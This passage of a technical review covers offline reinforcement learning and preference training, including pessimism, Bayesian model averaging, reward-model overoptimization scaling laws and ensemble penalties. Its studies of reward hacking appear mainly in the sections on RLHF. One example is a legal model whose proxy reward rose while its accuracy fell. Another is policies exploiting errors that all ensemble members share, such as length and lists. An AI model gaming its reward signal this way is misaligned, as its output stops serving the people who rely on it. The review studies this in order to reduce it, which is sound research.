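| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium, CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

ATAC beat imitation on all three Hopper datasets without any useful reward; imitation scored 3.6, 53.3 and 26.7. On Hopper medium, ATAC scored slightly higher with a reward of zero than with the true reward.

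Deleting the falls has a large effect of its own. On Hopper random, it accounts for most of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards. On Walker2d, it makes CQL fail even with the correct reward, so that failure is not evidence that CQL depends on the reward. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when no recorded episode has a proper ending. They also tuned one or two settings of most algorithms separately for each dataset and kind of reward, using the true scores of trial runs, so the true reward influenced the settings even when it was absent from training.

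Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Suppose every reward is 0 and a pessimistic method gives leaving the data a value of −100. With γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves after 50 steps has a value of about −61, and one that leaves after 500 steps about −0.7. The method will prefer the policy that stays longer, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In Hopper medium, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so staying in the data longer is nearly the same as hopping well. The recorded runs last 457 steps on average, while the policies that ATAC trained on zero rewards lasted almost the full 1,000.

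Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sufficiently pessimistic algorithms. Such an algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward is in the data while keeping the policy within recorded states and actions. If the policies that solve this constrained problem also do well under the true reward, training on a wrong reward does little harm.

The results fit this account where the bias is absent. All HalfCheetah episodes have the same length, and training on wrong rewards there mostly gave about the same scores as imitation. The medium-replay datasets contain many ways of staying upright, some much slower than others, so the algorithm needs a good reward to choose between them. More varied data can therefore make a method more sensitive to errors in the reward.

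The bias takes a different form in Meta-World. A successful run ends with a marker that the algorithm treats as staying in the data forever, while a failed run stops after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation when trained with wrong rewards. But Li and colleagues added the marker themselves, and it identifies the successful runs, much as a reward would.

A high score on Hopper medium is thus weak evidence that a method can use rewards to find better actions. ATAC covered most of the distance between imitation and EDAC on this dataset with no reward at all. We can't conclude that EDAC's score arose in the same way, because it was not among the algorithms tested. Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as well, and they propose a measure of a dataset's bias:

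best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return under the three wrong rewards).

Using normalized scores for ATAC, with 100 as the best possible, this is about 12 for Hopper medium and 1.9 for medium-replay.

These results are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against pessimism. If the proposed explanation is right, pessimism keeps the robot upright, and this may be what a user wants when the data contain only safe behavior. In 16 simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe steps from the data and ran ATAC unchanged. It stayed within the safety limit in 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized method on each task. In the four tasks that involve driving in circles, however, it exceeded the limit by a factor of about 3 to 6. If the data mostly show undesirable behavior, pessimism may also keep the policy close to that behavior even when the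 reward is correct.

### Averaging over possible environments

A Bayesian method rejects the premise that nothing will correct mistakes. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start from a set of environment models m that are all plausible given the data. If J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m, the two approaches are

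pessimistic: maximize over π the minimum over m of J(π, m)

Bayesian: maximize over π the average over m of J(π, m).

The average weights each model by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. The policy can use the whole history of the episode, so it can learn which model is right as it goes.

Suppose the data contain only arm A, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and arm B's chance of giving the same reward could be anything from 0 to 1. If a policy has to commit to one arm, the expected reward is 0.5 per pull either way, so it gains nothing by choosing B. Over 100 pulls, a sufficiently pessimistic policy would always pull A and collect about 50. A policy that tries B ten times and then keeps the better arm would collect about 90 if B gives the reward 90 percent of the time, and about 46 if B gives it 10 percent of the time.

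For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY. It trains an ensemble of 100 environment models as an approximate posterior, then trains a policy with long-term memory on simulated runs that each use a single model. Without a penalty, overestimation returns, and NEUBAY reduces it by using long runs. The target for a run of H steps is the sum of the simulated rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value at the end. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 in that final value adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps and less than 0.1 after 500.

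However, errors in the model accumulate over long runs, so NEUBAY ends a run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. MOReL also stops at uncertain points, but it assigns them a low reward, whereas NEUBAY uses the ordinary estimate of future value. A stricter limit on disagreement shortens the runs, and stopping at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data lowered the average locomotion score from 80.1 to 22.5.

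| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It does best where the recorded behavior is poor or varied. Ni and colleagues rank it among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On Walker2d random, it scored 34.1, compared with 27.9 for the best earlier method. On Hopper medium, it scored 54.2, while the best earlier method scored 110.8.

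Adding a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY raised its Hopper medium score to 105.8. On the same dataset, ATAC scored 94 when trained with zero rewards, so NEUBAY without the penalty may have lost the benefit of the survival instinct. Across the 12 locomotion datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average score, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. In AntMaze, every penalty seriously hurt performance.

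It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting during use. A version without memory averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, only about 4 points below the full method, and did slightly better than the full method on NeoRL, but it failed almost completely in AntMaze.

The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that learning during use can do harm. Ten pulls of a bad arm matter little in a simulation, but in a clinic they mean giving ten patients an untested drug. Maximizing the average return over models can also favor a policy with a small chance of disaster if the expected gain is large enough. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring penalties where safety matters most. They also suspect that the approximate posterior is not yet good enough for narrow datasets.

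### Which actions a penalty reorders

Milder versions of CQL, such as Lyu and colleagues' method, are based on the view that pessimism should be no stronger than necessary. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of the penalties can matter more than their size when a policy must handle new situations.

Their example is a simulated arm that must bring its hand to the center of a circle. During training, the shoulder sits at one of four points spaced 90 degrees apart on the circle, but it can be anywhere on the circle during testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change which movement is best. Penalties with this symmetry lower the value of a given movement by the same amount at all four points, while asymmetric penalties lower it by different amounts.

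Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks to reproduce values with each kind of penalty. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version, and the highest possible return is about 1.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, test return | Asymmetric, training return | Asymmetric, test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
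| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

With symmetric penalties, more pessimism improved the results, probably because it widened the gap between the best movement and the others. With asymmetric penalties of 0.1 or 1, the network still chose well at the four training points but often failed between them. It had wrongly learned that the values change as the scene rotates, and it extended that pattern to new angles. With a penalty of 10, it also failed at the training points.

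Two theorems support the argument for very wide networks. The first shows that if penalties are symmetric and the best action leads the others by a sufficient margin, test performance is optimal with high probability, however large the pessimism. The second shows that in some problems, mild asymmetric pessimism leads to a bad policy while much stronger symmetric pessimism leads to an optimal one.

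The proof of the first theorem appears to have a gap. It assumes that pessimistic values are no larger in size than the true ones, because the network's departure from symmetry can grow with the size of the values it has to learn. But underestimating a true value of 1 by 10 gives −9, which is larger in size. The required margin may therefore have to grow with the pessimism, and the experiment is the best evidence that strong pessimism is harmless here.

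In real offline learning, the penalties depend on where the data lie, so they will often be asymmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and added a loss that penalizes the policy for giving different outputs when the scene is rotated by 90 degrees. With data of mixed quality, the added loss raised the test return from 0.34 to 0.96. Adding rotated copies to the dataset, which is the more common approach, reached 0.68. Results for CQL were similar.

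Nearly all of this is compatible with pessimism, since the best policies in the first experiment came from heavily penalized values. The result counts against the idea that milder penalties are always better, and against penalties that depend on accidents of data collection. It is useful in practice only where someone knows the symmetry in advance, and the experiments cover only one simulated arm.

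## From control to preferences: what carries over and what changes

Training a language model on human preferences shares the main difficulty of offline control, because optimizing for high scores leads to behavior that the data doesn't cover. But the two problems differ in what is unknown, how errors spread and what can be learned from the labels, and these differences determine which forms of pessimism carry over.

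### How the two problems differ

In offline control, the learner gets no information about an action missing from the dataset. In preference training, the human labels are fixed, but the language model can write new responses at any time and the reward model will score them, though no person judges them. This resembles MOPO, in which a policy is trained on a learned model of the environment and has many chances to exploit the model's errors. Standard DPO is an exception because it samples no new responses.

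The learned model in MOPO can be wrong about what happens next. In text generation, the next state is simply the old text plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the uncertain quantity is therefore the reward and not the transitions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

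Researchers also usually treat a whole response as one action with one reward, which makes the problem a contextual bandit with prompts as its states. A bandit needs no Bellman updates, so errors can't accumulate through them. An error of 0.1 in the reward stays 0.1, whereas in the first section's example an error of 0.1 per update grew to 10. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead learns a value for each token. On summarization and dialogue tasks, this method reached about the same final reward as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

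Treating a response as one action makes the number of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so counting how often each one occurs in the data is useless. An estimate for a new response has to rely on its similarity to responses that people have judged. Ratios of probabilities are also hard to control. If training doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 10^30.

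Finally, preference labels depend only on differences in reward. The clinic's records show whether a patient recovered, but a preference label shows only that one response was preferred to another. No number of comparisons can therefore give a lower bound on the reward of a single response, only on the difference between its reward and that of another response or policy.

The three-term proof still applies, as long as the lower bounds for all policies use the same baseline.

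### Measuring overoptimization

Tracking how true quality changes during training takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

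Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward, measured from its starting level:

best-of-N: D(α − βD)

reinforcement learning: D(α − β log D)

Here α is the initial gain and β is how quickly overoptimization cancels it, and both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at D = α/(2β) and then falls. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at D = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

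Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

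Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. Independent, normally distributed errors, as in the first section's best-of-N example, shrink the true gain but never make it negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

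Other errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overestimates every response by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly. It also cites work showing that, depending on the errors, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in D fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

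Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models to measure how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward for each M. The peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M). On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000.

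Their theory explains why progress might be so slow. Suppose the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. No policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain more than

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than find the best relevant response among them. The maximum of m normal draws grows only as √(2 log m). This formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M, since moving further from the starting model does not help without data to guide the move.

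The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M). Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used human ratings of fixed collections of texts, including summaries and translations, and gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores. For a small KL divergence K, the gain in human rating is approximately A√K + BK, where A depends on how well the proxy tracks the ratings and B describes how the curve bends. Estimates of A and B from 30 percent of the items predicted the gain on the rest better than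 an estimate of A alone. But the test stopped at K = 0.10, while even best-of-2 sampling has a divergence of 0.19. The results cover only the start of the curve and cannot show whether human ratings eventually fall.

A fall in quality is easier to detect when answers are either right or wrong. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal reasoning model's proxy reward, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

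Updating the reward model can help. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ordinary PPO stagnated on a summarization task, while a version that retrained the reward model during the run kept improving. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining with new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

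### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adapted lower confidence bounds to preferences. They assume that the reward is linear,

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is a vector of unknown weights. The features might be the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer.

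Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to n comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Construct a confidence set around θ̂. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the two responses' features, and let Λ = λI + the average of zzᵀ. The set contains every θ with √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ w.
3. Give each policy its lowest value under any θ in the set, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

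The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons measure often and wide in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ if

w = C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where B is a limit on the length of θ, γ depends on the range of the rewards, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, step 3 has an exact solution:

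V̂(π) = (φ(π) − v)ᵀθ̂ − w √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)).

The first term is the estimated reward relative to a reference vector v, and the second is the penalty. Because the penalty uses the policy's average features, this is a policy-level bound. The three-term proof limits the loss relative to the best policy π* to

2w √((φ(π*) − v)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (φ(π*) − v)).

If λ is proportional to 1/n, w shrinks as 1/√n, and the loss shrinks at the same rate when the comparisons cover the best policy's features well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

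That constant can be very large. If L is the largest length of a feature vector, rewards lie between −LB and LB, and the proof gives 1/γ = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB). (The theorem's statement has LB in the exponents, but the proof requires 2LB.) So 1/γ is about 9.5 when LB = 1 and about 22,000 when LB = 5. When one response wins almost every time, the labels contain little information about how much better it is.

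The 1/√n rate also depends heavily on the reward being linear. When the reward is defined by d weights, a comparison of two responses gives information about every other response with related features. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about other responses. A real reward model probably lies somewhere between the two.

### Why the penalty needs a reference

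Zhu and colleagues explain the reference vector with two responses, one with features (1, 1) and reward θ₁ + θ₂, and the other with features (1, 0) and reward θ₁. Comparisons between them depend only on the difference in features, (0, 1), so the data can determine θ₂ but contain no information about θ₁.

Without a reference vector, the penalty for the first response is w√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)). This is about 10w at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Subtracting the reference vector v = (1, 0) leaves the features (0, 1), and the penalty never exceeds w. The algorithm then bounds how much better the first response is than the second, and the comparisons measure this difference.

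Subtracting v shifts the true value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the penalties. With v = (1, 0), the second response has no penalty, and with v = (1, 1), the first has none. If the data can't separate the two, the algorithm picks whichever response serves as the reference. The reference vector therefore acts as a default, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

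### A bandit where the greedy policy keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues construct a bandit with four actions and true weights θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9) to show that ordinary maximum likelihood is not enough. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, whose features differ only in the second position. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about θ₁. The third feature is 0 for every action, so it does not affect the choice.

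Although a₃ is better than a₂ by one point, a₂ wins their only comparison with probability σ(−1), about 27 percent. When a₂ wins, the fitted θ₁ is positive, because a higher θ₁ always makes that result more likely. Only the limit on the length of θ stops θ₁ from growing forever.

The table shows this unlucky case for 10,000 comparisons, with a fitted θ₂ of 0.1, w = 4/√n, a reference vector of zero, and the length limit B = 2 that Zhu and colleagues use.

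| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄. More comparisons of a₁ and a₂ do not help, because they carry no information about θ₁. The pessimistic policy picks a₄. The dataset covers a₄ well even though no comparison includes it, because a₄'s reward is θ₂, which the comparisons of a₁ and a₂ measure. With only 100 comparisons, the penalty on a₄ would be 0.4, and the pessimistic policy would pick a₃ and lose 0.1.

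According to the theorem, the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. The published proof of the first part covers only n above 500, but a simpler argument also covers smaller n. Whenever the fitted θ₁ is positive, a₁ has a higher estimate than a₄ and a₂ has a higher estimate than a₃, whatever θ₂ is. If a₂ beats a₃, the fitted θ₁ is positive unless a₁ wins nearly all its comparisons with a₂, which has a probability of at most about 2 percent. The expected loss is therefore at least about 0.26 for every n above 1.

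### Which assumptions fail for a neural reward model

The guarantee assumes fixed features and a reward that is exactly linear in them. Developers usually train all of a reward model's layers, so the features change along with the weights. Λ then no longer describes what the comparisons have measured.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a confidence set for smooth nonlinear rewards. Its width includes a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not shrink with more data. They describe removing this term as an open problem.

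The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more labels will narrow the ellipsoid around the wrong weights. The gold-model experiments can't reveal this problem either, because they define the gold model's preferences as correct.

The last step of the algorithm is also infeasible for a language model, because it requires finding the policy with the highest penalized value among all policies. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximating this step with CQL-style methods or with a term that keeps the policy near the original model. Their theorem does not cover these substitutes. Another approach uses several reward models to estimate the uncertainty of each response.

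### Labels for whole trajectories

In longer tasks, such as a conversation or a software agent's series of actions, people may judge only the complete sequence, called a trajectory. Zhu and colleagues extend their method to this case by applying the Bradley-Terry model to total rewards. The feature difference z becomes the difference between the two trajectories' summed features, and the rest of the algorithm is nearly the same. The algorithm needs known transitions to compute a policy's average features, which is a problem when users or software tools respond unpredictably, though not for text alone. The total reward also has a wider range than the reward for one step, so 1/γ can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

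OPAC, the algorithm in Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), does not require known transitions. It builds on Xie and colleagues' practical method. In each round, it searches for a reward function and a Q-function that together fit the trajectory labels, roughly satisfy the Bellman equation, and give the current policy a low value relative to the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy toward actions with high values.

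For H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of order H²√(C/n), where C is the optimal policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of trajectories. Reaching a given accuracy takes about H times as many trajectories as it would with a reward label at every step. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on H, even when transitions are deterministic and C is at most 2. With comparisons of trajectories instead of numerical labels, the dependence on H, C and n is the same, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

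All this assumes that the goal is to maximize the sum of the step rewards. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that any offline method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and the behavior policy chooses at random. The coverage coefficient is only 2, because the behavior policy takes each right action half the time. If the label is the number of right actions, every trajectory gives some information about every step. But if the label is 1 only when all 20 actions are right, about one trajectory in a million is labeled 1, and the others hardly narrow down which actions are right. A mathematical proof is similar, since one wrong step can invalidate it.

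Treating the whole sequence as one action does not avoid the problem, because the correct sequence then has a coverage coefficient of about a million. But Ren and Xie find conditions under which other goals can still be learned with a reasonable amount of data. Roughly, the trajectory label and the targets in the Bellman updates must both preserve enough information to tell different sets of step rewards apart.

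## Penalizing uncertain responses with reward-model ensembles

Pessimistic maximum likelihood requires a search over all policies, which is infeasible for a language model. A simpler approach changes only the reward. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, combine their scores for each response into one conservative score, and use that score in reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. This method penalizes each response separately, as SAC-N penalizes each action.

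### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules:

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_k

variance penalty: m − λ × average of (r_i − m)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mean is not pessimistic, because one ensemble member with a very high score can raise it.

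Suppose five reward models all give response X a score of 2, and give response Y scores of 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1. Y has a mean of 3, a minimum of 1 and a variance of 1.6, so it ranks above X by the mean but below X by the minimum. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean puts Y first if λ is below 0.625 and X first if it is above. Doubling every score would double the mean and the minimum but quadruple the variance, so a suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

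Scores from different reward models also may not be comparable. Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, so two models can agree on every comparison and still differ by 10 points on every response. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model, and the ensemble would act like a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small multiple of [r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂)]² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

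### Tests with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold model replaces human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most experiments used five reward models with 44 million each. The reward models started from the same pretrained network and had the same training data. They differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the labels in one version of the dataset.

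In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved final performance over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were selected by its minimum or with a variance penalty.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. A weight of 0.01 is very weak by itself, because in the formula for the optimal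 policy a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^100, compared with e^5 at a weight of 0.2.

With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20 percent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Maximizing the mean alone apparently led the policy to responses that only some of the reward models scored too highly, which the penalty discourages. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth model added little.

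These models are far smaller than current ones. The simulated labels may also make ensembles look more effective than they would be with human labels. Unlike randomly reversed labels, human judgments may consistently favor a feature such as length, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same preference.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A "fine-tuning ensemble" consists of five reward models from one pretraining run,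 and a "pretraining ensemble" takes one from each run.

The 25 largest reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two models chose the same summary 43 percent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26 percent of the time if they came from different runs.

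The scores of the winning summaries show a similar pattern. The reward model that chose the winner scored it about 2.2 points higher than an average summary. The difference was about 1.96 points when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from different runs. Comparing a reward model with others from its own pretraining run thus reveals less than half of the overestimate revealed by models from other runs.

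The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. The win rate with a single reward model was 85.3 percent.

| Rule | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 |

Varying the pretraining seed across the ensemble helped more than any choice of rule for combining the rewards. The plain mean did best, except with smaller reward models, where the pessimistic rules were slightly ahead. Much of an ensemble's benefit may therefore come from averaging out errors rather than from pessimism.

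Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point and exposed more errors. With the smallest reward models, reducing the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Subtracting a standard deviation from the ensemble mean did not prevent the drop. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors. Comparisons by a separate prompted language model showed more overoptimization.

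Eisenstein and colleagues also identified specific behaviors that the ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training with a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the ensemble members gave higher rewards to these changes, so disagreement among them did little to reveal the problem.

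Adding more members to an ensemble does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 1. The spread among the members reflects only the independent part, so a variance penalty does not account for the shared part.

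Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as the ensemble grows, the performance of the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, provided the reward models' errors are unbiased. If the models share errors, overoptimization persists.

Even if the models' errors are independent, the ensemble may need to be large. If each model's reward error has a standard deviation of 1, the error of the average over n models has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The optimal policy's log probabilities depend on the reward divided by the KL weight, so with a weight of 0.1, it takes 100 models to reduce the typical error in a response's log probability to 1.

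### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favorable distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

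min over q of {average of r under q + β × KL(q, p)}.

This is the problem of maximizing reward with a KL penalty again, with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form:

q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. The lowest total is −β log Z, so the cautious reward is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The distribution q* shifts probability toward low scores, and more so when β is small.

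Each rule follows from this formula under particular conditions:

- When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and r̃ approaches the mean.
- When β approaches 0, the lowest score dominates the average, and r̃ approaches the minimum.
- When r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

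The variance penalty can fail badly when the scores are not normally distributed. If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 5 and the other two give it a 1, the mean is 4.2, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −8.60 |

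Below β = 0.4, the variance penalty puts the reward below 1, the lowest score any member gave. No weighted average of the ten scores is that low. At β = 0.1, the penalty even ranks this response below one that all ten members score at 0, although every member scores this response higher. At β = 1, the penalty is too lenient because it does not account for the two low scores being much further from the mean than the eight high ones.

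Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and its result tends to be too high when there are few members. But the variance is also hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is about 71 percent of the true variance.

They set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves no separate λ to tune. They acknowledge that the derivation doesn't require this, since one constant limits the policy and the other limits the imaginary adversary. This choice also implies far more pessimism than in earlier work. A KL weight of 0.01 gives λ = 50, while Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. With k members, the exact formula exceeds the minimum by at most β log k, which is 0.016 for five members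 at β = 0.01. At such low KL weights, the formula is practically the same as taking the minimum.

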